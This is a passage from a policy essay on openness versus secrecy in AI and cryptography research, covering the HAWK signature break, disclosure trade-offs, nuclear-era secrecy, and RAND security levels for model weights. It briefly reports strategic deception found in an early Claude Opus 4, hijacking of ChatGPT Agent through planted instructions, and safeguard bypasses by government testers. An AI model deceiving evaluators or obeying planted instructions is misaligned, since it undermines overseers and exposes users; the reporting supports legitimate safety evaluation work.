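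In *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, Straznickas and Weis (2026) estimate that the attack reduces the number of basic operations needed to recover a key for HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions meant for real use, from 2^150 to 2^108. That is about four trillion times fewer, but still far more than any computer can perform. For the larger HAWK-1024, the number falls from 2^288 to 2^182. The attack completely breaks HAWK-256, the practice version. The Hacker News (2026) put the expected time to recover a HAWK-256 key at three hours and 42 minutes on one 96-core server.

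In less than a week, a newcomer with a capable AI found a serious weakness that two years of expert review had missed. The newcomer depended on openness, since the design, the practice target and the earlier partial attack were all public.

The insiders had come close to finding the attack, however. Van Gent says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that only one modest step had been missing. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says that three or four earlier attacks came very close, and that a human reached similar results later the same week. Cryptography Engineering (2026), a blog on applied cryptography, describes the attack as a more thorough use of tools the field already had. The case is better evidence that insiders and outsiders build on each other's published work than that outsiders see what insiders cannot.

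It also raises a problem for supporters of openness, because the AI that found the flaw was closed, and a secret programme could use the same kind of model to check its own designs. If AI reviewers keep getting cheaper, having many human outsiders will matter less. But outsiders would still have a reason to look for flaws, while an embarrassed or hurried developer may not.

Outside testers have found faults in AI models too. In May 2025 Anthropic published an assessment of an early version of Claude Opus 4 by Apollo Research, an outside evaluation group. Apollo had found so much strategic deception that it advised against releasing that version. In July 2025 the Commerce Department's AI centre found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. The testers could take over the agent's session about half the time by combining these flaws with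 a trick that made the AI obey an attacker. Britain's government-run AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested.

None of these testers needed public weights, because the companies gave them access, sometimes before release and sometimes with safeguards switched off. The cases therefore support outside scrutiny, which is only part of what supporters of open research want. They also show how much this scrutiny depends on the goodwill of the company, which chooses the testers and decides how long they have. Nobody keeps count of the faults that outside testers look for and miss.

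Open weights let outsiders test a model without its developer's cooperation. In September 2025 the Commerce centre evaluated models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, by downloading the weights and running them on its own machines. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. The centre is part of a government that competes with China, so it had a motive to find fault, but other researchers could download the same weights and check its findings.

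### Faults found in public get fixed

The HAWK team withdrew the scheme on 29 July 2026, one day after Anthropic published the attack. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* now lists it as withdrawn. Doubling the key size would have restored the lost security, but HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, and the team judged that the repaired version could not compete. No product used HAWK, so nobody had to replace it.

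The fault came to light under nearly ideal conditions. Anthropic had told the designers privately in June, which gave them several weeks to check the attack. Anyone who doubted it could run the code against the practice version and watch it forge a signature. The designers were academics whose reputations depended more on being right than on HAWK being adopted, and NIST would have rejected the scheme if they had not withdrawn it.

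Faults in AI models are rarely so clear-cut. OpenAI fixed the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, but those were ordinary software flaws in the product around the model. Deception is harder to remove and measure. After Apollo's warning, Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4 further and reported that the problem had largely gone, based mainly on its own tests. Researchers have been publishing ways around AI safeguards since ChatGPT appeared, and the British institute could still defeat every system it tried. Publication has helped somewhat, since the institute's experts needed about ten minutes to defeat one model and more than seven hours to defeat another released six months later.

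Someone also has to check each reported fault, and AI is making checking the slow part. Alongside the HAWK attack, Anthropic published a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, a cipher used almost everywhere. Mythos Preview devised it in about a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct, because the attack takes far too much computing to run in full. Cryptography Engineering warns that models are much better at producing results that look real than results that are real. An open programme would receive many real results and many that only look real.

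Fixing faults can also lag behind finding them. Anthropic describes security teams struggling to sort, verify and fix all the software bugs that language models now find. A science agency could help without building any models, by paying people to reproduce reported faults and repair shared tools. University researchers get little credit for such work, and companies have little incentive to do it for one another.

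Outsiders need to know what a developer has found before they can press for a fix, and developers have a poor record on disclosure. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project, scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they reveal. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall comes from new questions and newly added companies, but the researchers also concluded that earlier progress had reversed. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety document for the model about three weeks later. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of advanced models with downloadable weights, found that safety practices differed widely between developers and between countries, and that there was no common standard for deciding when to release weights.

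A government programme could make disclosure a condition of funding, which is an advantage over voluntary promises. But disclosure alone does not fix the problems it reveals. From 1932 the US Public Health Service watched about 400 Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, without treating them, even after penicillin became the standard cure. Its researchers published their results in medical journals for decades. Few readers objected, and those who did had no power to stop the study. It ended only in 1972, after a former employee took the story to the press.

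### Disclosure helps defenders more than attackers

The argument that openness makes AI safer comes from computer security, where researchers usually warn a program's maker about a flaw, wait for a fix and then publish. AI researchers took up the argument in 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Critics replied that attackers would build their own version anyway and that defenders needed the model to prepare.

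*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) asks whether the lesson also applies to AI. It argues that publishing helps attackers only to the extent that they can use the knowledge and would not have got it otherwise. The people who gain most are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it. Among them, scientific insights are most useful to strong teams, code to weaker ones, and weights to those who cannot afford to train a model.

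The same two conditions apply to defenders, but how much publication helps them also depends on three more. Enough people must work on the problem, an effective solution must exist, and it must be easy to distribute. Software flaws usually meet these conditions, because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks and send it to millions of machines overnight. The conditions are harder to meet in other fields. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from any ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Publishing the details of uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have helped countries build nuclear bombs but would not have helped anyone survive a nuclear attack.

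Shevlane and Dafoe argue that much AI misuse is closer to the master-key case than to software flaws, because the weaknesses it exploits are hard to fix. For example, criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognizing each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

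Whether publishing a flaw reduces the total damage depends on how quickly it is then fixed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a widely used AI system has a dangerous flaw. If nobody publishes it, a few attackers who found it on their own do $1 million of damage a month until the developer's staff discover and fix it after 24 months. If a researcher publishes it immediately, more attackers exploit it and the damage rises to $10 million a month until it is fixed.

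| Invented case | Damage over two years |
|---|---|
| Nobody publishes | $24 million |
| Researcher publishes; fix takes one month | $10 million |
| Researcher publishes; fix takes six months | $60 million |
| Researcher publishes; fix takes one month, but a fifth of the damage continues on systems that nobody updates | $56 million |
| Researcher warns the developer privately; fix takes six months; researcher then publishes | $6 million |

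Publishing saves $14 million if the fix takes one month, but costs an extra $36 million if it takes six. The break-even point is 2.4 months. In general, publishing is better when *pt* is less than *qs*, where *q* is the monthly damage for *s* months if everyone keeps quiet, and *p* is the monthly damage for *t* months after publication.

Private warning comes out best in this example, and it is roughly what Anthropic did with HAWK. But if the developer ignores the warning, the result is the $24 million case again, which is why security researchers usually set a deadline for publication. The answer also changes if attackers already know about the flaw. If they were doing $8 million of damage a month before anyone published, silence would cost $192 million, and publishing would be right even if the fix took six months.

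Open weights resemble software that some users never update. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. Users can remove the safeguards or train the model to be better at something harmful, and those who want the dangerous version have good reason to refuse an update. Seger and colleagues argue that some future models will be too risky to release openly, at least at first, and that developers can get many of the benefits of openness by giving vetted researchers special access instead.

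Supporters of open weights can fairly reply that most studies of the misuse of open models had not measured the added risk when Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues reviewed them in 2024. The added risk is the harm that attackers could do with an open model beyond what they could already do with search engines and other tools. In the terms of the example, most of the studies had not shown that *p* was much larger than *q*. Researchers also depend on open weights for much of their work on how models function. But the added risk grows with the model's ability, so studies of 2023 models are weak evidence about the risk from a model that can find flaws in cryptographic designs.

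People who want to publish often add that someone else will soon publish the same work anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse and ask researchers to consider which policy they would want the whole field to follow. The point applies especially to a funding agency, because its rules cover hundreds of research groups.

Publishing methods and code may also make AI less safe even if they contain no flaw for anyone to exploit. Bostrom's main worry is that it would bring competitors closer together. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, and the leader has less time to work on safety before others catch up. Suppose the leading team needs six more months to build and test its controls after the rest of the system is ready. With a year's lead, it can finish them and still be first, but with a month's lead, finishing them would let a less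 careful rival go first. The same problem arises if a safe system runs more slowly than an unsafe one. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, likewise warn that a race between the United States and China would weaken safety practices.

Bostrom therefore judges each kind of openness differently. Sharing safety techniques seems "unambiguously good" to him if it gives away little else, and he generally welcomes openness about a project's goals and governance. He thinks openness about capabilities helps society prepare but may speed up the race. He is most doubtful about open science and code when very powerful AI is near. He thought they might do little harm while it was still far off, since the knowledge would have spread anyway by the time it mattered. In late 2026, it is much harder to assume that very powerful AI is still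 far off.

This objection is stronger the closer a science agency's work is to the frontier. Code from a university group two years behind the companies will not change who wins. But a national programme that overtook the companies and then published its methods would let every competitor catch up.

### Closed programmes hide their faults

The US Atomic Energy Commission kept some of its work secret to avoid embarrassment. In April 1947, a few months after the commission took over from the Manhattan Project, one of its officials wrote a policy memo calling for secrecy over any document on experiments with human subjects that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits" (Deseret News, 1994).

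By then, doctors had injected seventeen people with plutonium to learn what the body does with it. Later in 1947 the commission's general manager, Carroll Wilson, required that such experiments offer the patient a reasonable hope of benefit and that the patient consent in writing. The seventeen injections met neither condition, and the commission would declassify only experiments that met both. A presidential committee that investigated in the 1990s, whose report the Department of Energy has published, found that this was why the commission kept the injections secret.

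The policy could also have kept ordinary safety information secret. According to source notes the Department of Energy published with the report, declassification staff at first applied the policy to routine checks on plant workers and to known accidents, including cases in which plutonium had entered someone's body. An army colonel told them that only deliberate experiments needed to be secret. Doctors at other plants could have used the accident records to protect workers there.

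In December 1949 the commission's plutonium factory at Hanford, Washington, deliberately released radioactive material into the air. The test, known as the Green Run, was meant to help the United States detect Soviet plutonium production from a distance. Operators normally let spent fuel cool for 90 to 100 days before processing it, but this time they used much fresher fuel. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993) put the release at almost 28,000 curies. Nobody warned the people living downwind, who could have avoided fresh local milk, the main way radioactive iodine reaches children. The public learned of the test in 1986, after activists asked for Hanford's early records. The Department of Energy's *ACHRE Report* says reporters and citizens found references to it among 19,000 pages of documents.

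According to AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995), the presidential committee concluded that the radiation had probably done less harm than the secrecy and the later failures to deal honestly with the public. This was a judgment based on incomplete records. The history also complicates the case for having a science agency lead, because the Atomic Energy Commission was a civilian agency. Congress had taken the bomb programme away from the army in 1946 to put it under civilian control, but this did not subject the commission to outside scrutiny.

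Secrecy can also stop outsiders from improving on an invention. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied this using the secrecy orders that the US Patent Office issued during the Second World War. More than 11,000 applications, about one in 25, received an order that forbade the inventor to disclose the invention. Four agencies reviewed the applications. Any one could trigger an order, but all four had to agree to lift it, which took between two and six months. Officials tended to leave orders in place as a precaution. In November 1945 the government cancelled nearly all of them at once, which let Gross compare inventions that had been secret for different lengths of time.

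Later patents cited the long-secret inventions less often, and Gross attributed this to a missing generation of follow-on work. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), citing an earlier version of the study, reported that secret patents filed in 1945, which spent only months under a secrecy order, received 15% more citations than those filed in 1940. Firms that had received many orders moved their research into other fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Gross measured invention, not safety, so the study bears on AI only by analogy. But if secrecy keeps outsiders from building on an AI system, it probably also keeps them from working out how to make it safer.

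Gross's other main finding favours secrecy. New technical terms in the titles of secret patents rarely appeared in other publications until the war was over, so the orders seem to have kept the technology out of public view. The Manhattan Project, which Gross excluded from the analysis, was less successful at keeping its secrets from spies. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one, the philosopher Toby Ord stresses how far Soviet spies penetrated the bomb project and doubts that similar secrecy would gain much time for AI safety work. In another, Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy can badly damage an organization's deliberations, because the people who would have raised an objection never hear of the plan. Rivals could therefore learn more about a closed AI programme through spying than its potential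 critics know.

### Closed programmes with strong internal review

Some secret programmes have nevertheless been very safe. The US Navy has run nuclear-powered vessels with secret designs since 1955 without a known reactor accident. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who built the programme, made its engineers responsible for a reactor from design to disposal and personally interviewed the officers who would run it. The programme's director now serves an eight-year term and answers to both the Navy and the Energy Department, so a captain or shipyard in a hurry has little power to pressure the director. Civilian reactor experts with security clearances have also reviewed the designs.

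The Navy did something similar for its submarines' hulls and piping after the USS *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. Under the SUBSAFE programme, the people who certify a submarine as safe are separate from those responsible for its cost and schedule. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963 and has lost one since, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which had not been fully certified. In 2003 the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* cited both naval programmes as models for NASA, a civilian agency that did much of its work in public and had lost two shuttles and fourteen astronauts.

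Secrecy does not explain the Navy's success, since the Soviet navy was at least as secretive and had a string of reactor accidents, including an explosion during refuelling in 1985 that killed ten people. Having reviewers who understand the danger is not enough either. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Parker Jones, a safety engineer at the government's Sandia laboratory, concluded in a secret 1969 review that a single switch had prevented one of them from exploding. Sandia engineers pressed for safer designs, but the armed forces kept older bombs in service for many years. The public did not see Jones's review until 2013.

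The Atomic Energy Commission's era offers a weaker example of internal review. Officials set up a separate safety panel to consider each release in tests of radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material over an area. In an account published by the Department of Energy, the presidential committee credited the planners with trying to limit the risk but noted that classification ruled out any public notice or discussion. Even if a safety panel limits exposure, people downwind have no chance to object when the tests are secret.

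The good closed programmes had reviewers who could stop the work and were not responsible for the schedule. An AI programme could copy that arrangement, but it would be harder to tell whether the reviews were working. Naval engineers knew what a reactor accident was and understood the physics well enough to say how one would start. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how an advanced AI model might fail, so a small group of cleared reviewers could share a mistaken idea of what to look for. That is a good reason to publish safety findings and accident reports even if the weights and training methods stay secret.

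## Who decides what is published: fission, cryptography and AI

Even an open AI programme would sometimes have to withhold a result, such as a working attack on software that hospitals use. Somebody has to decide which results to withhold and for how long, and what to do about a researcher who disagrees. American scientists and officials argued about these questions in 1939 over nuclear fission and in the 1970s over cryptography. In late 2026 they are arguing about them again over discoveries made by AI models.

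### Between full publication and classification

| Rule | How it works | Who decides | What happens to someone who refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Researchers publish when they are ready | Authors and journals | Does not arise |
| Voluntary delay | Researchers agree to hold a result for a while | Each researcher | Colleagues may disapprove, but the refuser gets the credit for publishing first |
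| Review before publication | A committee or agency reads the paper and may ask for changes | The reviewers advise or rule, depending on the scheme | Nothing if the scheme is voluntary; loss of funding if it is a grant condition |
| Staged release | A developer releases a weaker version or a partial account, watches what happens, then releases more | The developer | Nothing, unless a contract or law requires it |
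| Disclosure to affected parties first | The finder warns those who can fix the fault, usually with a deadline | The finder | A finder who gives no warning loses goodwill; a developer who ignores one faces publication |
| Classification | The government makes the information secret | Officials with legal authority | Loss of clearance or job, or prosecution |

Every option between full publication and classification depends heavily on consent. In 2019 OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages over nine months, starting with the smallest version. Two computer science graduates from Brown University built and released their own copy of the full model in August, about three months before OpenAI released the original. They broke no rule, because OpenAI's policy applied only to OpenAI.

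How long to delay publication depends on whether publishing would help attackers more than defenders, which varies with how quickly anyone can fix the fault. But a delay is no use if another laboratory publishes first, a problem physicists ran into within weeks of discovering fission.

### Fission, 1939–1940

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found evidence that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany and was working in New York, saw that if each split released enough new neutrons, they would split more atoms in a chain reaction, perhaps making a bomb possible. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's laboratory in Paris was likely to look for those neutrons. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to him and raised the idea of not publishing the results, but Joliot-Curie did not reply.

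By mid-March both groups had found the neutrons. Joliot-Curie's team published its result in *Nature*. The New York physicists, including Enrico Fermi, who disliked secrecy, sent their papers to the *Physical Review* but asked the editor not to print them yet. Szilard's allies then cabled Paris and Britain to propose that physicists submit papers as usual, so that the date of receipt protected their claim to have been first, and that journals delay printing. British physicists were willing to cooperate.

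Joliot-Curie refused, because an American news report had already described related work and his team doubted that every laboratory would comply. The New York group then published too. On 22 April the Paris team estimated that each fission released about 3.5 neutrons, which was too high but encouraged others to think a chain reaction was possible. Two days later the Hamburg chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the German War Office that uranium might yield an explosive far more powerful than any in use. German scientists might have reached that conclusion anyway, since fission had been discovered in Berlin.

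Physicists had published nearly 100 papers on fission by the end of 1939. In the spring of 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences, to organize a review of fission papers before publication. Journal editors sent the papers to a committee of scientists, which advised whether printing them would be dangerous. If an author agreed to wait, the journal recorded the date it had received the paper and could print it after the war. Louis Turner of Princeton had just written a paper suggesting that ordinary uranium could be turned into a new element usable for chain reactions, the principle behind the plutonium bomb. He held it back, and the *Physical Review* printed it in 1946.

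The committee had no legal power, but American physicists largely cooperated. By then Germany was overrunning western Europe, few laboratories could do the work, and a handful of journals printed nearly all of it. Joliot-Curie, the best-known dissenter, was soon in occupied Paris and could no longer publish.

Because of this secrecy, Germany may have missed a cheap route to a reactor. Fermi and Szilard had found that very pure graphite absorbed few enough neutrons to work in a reactor, and they kept the result secret. In 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite that was probably impure and concluded that graphite would not work. The German project relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much Bothe's error mattered, because cost also influenced the choice and some German scientists suspected that his graphite was impure.

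But withholding research could also reveal that it was important. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing work on fission. He concluded that their governments were building a bomb and wrote to tell Stalin.

### NSF and the National Security Agency, 1975–1982

The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's own. It had little academic competition until the 1970s, when university researchers, some with NSF grants, began inventing ciphers for business and private use. In 1975 NSA told NSF that the law gave NSA control over funding for cryptography research. NSF's lawyers found no such law. In 1977 NSF agreed to send NSA relevant proposals for technical review, but did not agree to let NSA veto them on security grounds.

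That summer an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned a professional engineering society that presenting cryptography at an international conference could break arms-export rules. Martin Hellman of Stanford, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, presented his students' work himself at a conference in October, because the university's lawyers thought he would be easier to defend than they would. In 1978 NSA had a secrecy order placed on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin whose research NSF had funded. Breaking such an order can mean two years in prison. The government lifted Davida's order within about two months, after his university protested.

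In August 1980 Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of the widely used RSA cipher, learned that NSF would not fund the cryptographic part of his latest proposal because NSA wanted to fund it instead. Adleman had not applied to NSA and feared that taking its money would let it control the results. NSF had let NSA interfere in a grant decision, and it reversed itself and funded the work only after Adleman objected publicly and the dispute reached the press.

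NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, had meanwhile asked the American Council on Education, which represents universities, to find a compromise. The council convened the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose members included Hellman, Davida and NSA's general counsel. NSA would have preferred a law requiring researchers to submit their papers, but in February 1981 the group recommended a voluntary trial. Authors would send NSA their manuscripts, and NSA would reply quickly and explain any objection as far as secrecy allowed. Authors who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with two members chosen by NSA and three by the President's science adviser from a list supplied by the National Academy of Sciences. Authors could also ignore the advice without penalty. Davida dissented, arguing that restraints would damage research that civilians needed to protect their own data.

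Only some researchers took part, and NSA objected to few papers. The scheme faded during the 1980s without a formal judgment of whether it had worked. In 1989 Xerox agreed to an NSA request not to publish a paper on new ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle. A copy reached John Gilmore, an activist and programmer, who posted it on the internet. The government took no action against him.

Inman wanted to extend voluntary review to other fields. He was by then deputy director of the CIA, and in January 1982 he proposed that peer reviewers consider possible harm to the nation before research began and again before publication. He named computer hardware, lasers and crop forecasts as possible subjects. Most scientists' organizations opposed the idea, and a National Academy panel chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, spent that year looking for a better rule.

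The panel advised against restricting university research unless four conditions held: the technology was developing quickly, with little time between basic science and use; it had direct military applications; sharing it would give the Soviet Union a significant near-term military benefit; and the United States was the only source, or the other sources were friendly countries that guarded the information equally well. The last condition is hard to meet for mathematics, because mathematicians can work on the same problems in any country. For research that met all four conditions but did not need classification, the panel suggested giving the funding agency a short time to comment on manuscripts, but no veto.

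### Directive 189 and "fundamental research"

In *National Security Decision Directive 189* (1985), President Reagan took a simpler approach than the panel. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied work in science and engineering whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". It distinguishes fundamental research from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production, whose results usually stay private for commercial or security reasons.

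The results of fundamental research are to stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over federally funded work at universities and laboratories, the government must classify it. The funding agency must decide whether to classify the work before awarding a grant, contract or cooperative agreement, and must review its awards periodically afterwards. No agency may restrict how researchers conduct or report unclassified research, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

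Scientists welcomed this. *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, an editorial in *Physics Today*, called it a milestone. But *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described the final exception as a loophole. A memorandum sent to the cabinet with the directive had stressed that agencies could still use existing laws to control unclassified information, without mentioning any need for caution. The exception has mattered in practice. In a 2001 handout, COGR, an association of research universities, complained that Congress had moved all satellites, including research satellites and their data, under stricter export controls.

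Export law also makes compromise awkward. Its exemption for fundamental research generally applies only while researchers are free to publish. A university that accepts security review of its papers can lose the exemption, and may then need a licence before some of its foreign students can work on the project.

The directive is still the basic federal policy. National security adviser Condoleezza Rice confirmed in November 2001 that it remained in effect. AAU's *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted* reproduces a later Defense Department memorandum that applied it to contracts. No president is known to have revoked it, but any president could do so without asking Congress. The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), which the law requires OSTP's director to submit, says that protecting sensitive technology must not unduly slow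 innovation, and warns that potential adversaries are trying to steal American technology.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

In November and December 2026, AI companies handled two sets of discoveries in cryptography very differently. One set concerned lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind several of the new standards meant to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic showed its results to several academic cryptographers on 16 November and published them two weeks later. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), released the same day, explained that the new attack would need a large quantum computer and far more computation than known attacks, so the standards were not in practical danger.

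The Cryptography Incident Review Group has 21 members, mostly professors, from several countries. It advises on how to disclose a break but cannot order anyone to wait. Its efforts did not prevent a panic. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) recounts that rumours spread before publication and that news of the group's existence made them worse. Still, independent experts explained the results to the public within two weeks of seeing them.

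The other discoveries are still secret. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that researchers at each company, testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses did not affect the quantum-resistant standards and posed no immediate threat to the public.

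The government did more than advise on timing. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies had been talking to NSA and the Commerce Department's AI centre since the summer, that the administration asked them to pause this line of work, and that officials feared China could steal it. According to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, Anthropic has been holding off since October and Google since November, and OpenAI has also paused. NSA is considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work and a "first look" at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them.

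Directive 189 gave the government little to use here because it covers federally funded research. The companies paid for their own work and did it partly to test products. The general classification rules apply only to information that the government owns, produces or controls. These limits help explain why NSA asked for a pause, and why clearances and a first look would be such a large change.

Suppose a university team with an NSF grant had found the same weaknesses. Under its standard award conditions, NSF funds unclassified research that can be released to the public, and asks researchers to tell the programme officer promptly if they think a result may need classification. NSF cannot classify anything itself, so it would have to refer the result to an agency that can, most likely NSA. OSTP's director can also classify research, but the office has no code-breakers to advise on the decision.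 If nobody classified the result, Directive 189 would bar NSF from stopping the paper.

These rules would not have required the team to warn the maintainers of the affected software or to wait while they fixed it. If anything, NSF discourages waiting, since it expects grantees to publish significant findings promptly, and the funders of the Human Genome Project demanded even faster release of its data. The team could have chosen to warn the maintainers privately, as Anthropic did over HAWK, but NSF's rules would also have allowed it to put the attack online that night.

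Classification would be harder for a national effort that trained frontier models under an NSF cooperative agreement. Under Directive 189, the agency decides before the award whether to classify the research, but a general-purpose model may later produce a dangerous result in a field nobody had considered. If NSF classified the whole project as a precaution, it would lose the openness that was the reason for choosing a science agency. An unclassified project would need a way to handle unexpected dangerous results within days, which periodic reviews designed for university grants do not provide.

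The secrecy has also made it harder for outsiders to protect themselves. On 3 December, NIST (2026), which sets the civilian standards, expressed confidence in its quantum-resistant algorithms and urged organizations to switch to them faster, but it did not say which older algorithms were weakened. Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that, as he understands it, experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy. Others have tried to work out the details, including the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who inferred from the algorithms NSA's guidance flagged that the secret might be an attack on a common type of elliptic-curve encryption. As with the missing fission papers, rivals can get a hint about where to look from what the government leaves out. Meanwhile, system owners have to plan expensive upgrades based on rumours.

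### Whether scientists can police publication

The best argument for letting scientists decide is that they can judge a result quickly and have some influence over one another. In 1940 physicists understood the danger of fission papers before most officials did, and editors could delay publishing those papers without a law because authors kept credit for being first. The cryptographers who reviewed Anthropic's lattice results could tell that an impressive theorem was no practical threat. An agency that both breaks codes and protects them has a conflict of interest, since a weakness that endangers the public may also help it to spy. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports responsible disclosure and coordination with security agencies, but distinguishes caution about publishing from slowing discovery. She is a Turing Award winner and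 co-founder of a company that sells encryption products, and she argues that cryptography has grown strong through open attempts to break it.

Government reviewers also have trouble preventing restricted research from being done elsewhere. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Geo News also cites estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. Anthropic had paused by October, so if rivals could find the same weaknesses 90 days later, they might have them by January 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to safer cryptography in the first half of 2027, and most organizations will take longer. This comparison is rough, because a general lead in AI is a poor guide to when someone will make a particular discovery, but it suggests that rivals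 may find the weaknesses before the repairs are finished.

The best case against relying on scientists to withhold dangerous results is that one group can undo everyone else's restraint by publishing. Nick Bostrom and two colleagues named this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016. Suppose each group able to make a dangerous discovery has a 95% chance of keeping quiet and decides independently. The chance that all keep quiet is 0.95³, or about 86%, with 3 groups, and 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, with 20. Real groups influence one another, so the true figures would differ, but capable AI increases the number of groups able to make such discoveries. For example, the researcher who broke HAWK with Anthropic's model was not an expert on lattices.

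Scientists also can no longer control publication through journals, which is how the 1940 scheme worked. Physicists then needed a journal to reach the field, but a researcher today can post a paper or a program online in minutes. Scientists may also be unable to judge the harm a publication would do, because they do not know which systems an enemy uses or what its spies already have. VandeHei argues that NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models and handle an unexpected encryption crisis. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the government is right to make the decisions about code-breaking research.

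The historical record supports letting scientists decide what to publish when delays are short and the subject is narrow, especially if few groups can do the work and authors lose little by waiting. It gives little reason to rely on a voluntary scheme to keep a secret for years. A science agency could make short delays a condition of its grants, requiring teams to warn those who can fix a dangerous fault and to wait a fixed number of days before publishing. It would probably need a statute or a new presidential directive to do this lawfully, because Directive 189 does not let an agency impose even a 30-day wait on unclassified research.

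## Security: what an open research system can and cannot protect

Withholding a dangerous result achieves little if a foreign intelligence service can copy it from the laboratory's computers. This is the most serious objection to running a national AI effort through universities, and it has three premises:

1. A national AI effort would hold weights and methods whose theft would do serious harm.
2. Universities and shared research computers cannot stop a capable state from stealing them.
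3. Security strong enough to stop such a state would end the openness that justified choosing a science agency.

If all three are true, a science agency must either lose its most dangerous work to spies or give up open research.

### What a thief would gain

OpenAI reportedly spent $78 million on computing to train GPT-4, and Google nearly $200 million on Gemini Ultra, according to figures cited in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Running such a model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. A thief who copies the weights avoids nearly all of the training expense and can use the model without safeguards or monitoring.

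Methods are valuable too. A later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reports that from 2012 to 2023 better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer who steals two years' worth of methods needs only an eighth of the computing to reach the same performance. Some methods fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation, which makes them much easier to steal than terabytes of weights.

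Theft does less harm if the thief would soon have caught up anyway. If Chinese models are about 90 days behind American ones, stolen weights might save a Chinese developer three months. The weights would be far more useful to a criminal group or a poor country that could never train such a model.

Theft from an effort that builds frontier models would therefore do serious harm. There is little reason to expect serious harm from theft at an effort that gives researchers computing time, if they mostly use models that anyone can download. RAND points out that guarding one copy of a public model is pointless. Most safety research also contains little worth stealing, though an unpublished way around a widely used safeguard would be an exception.

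### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed more than thirty experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels, each including all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
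| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Separate machines for weights; software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
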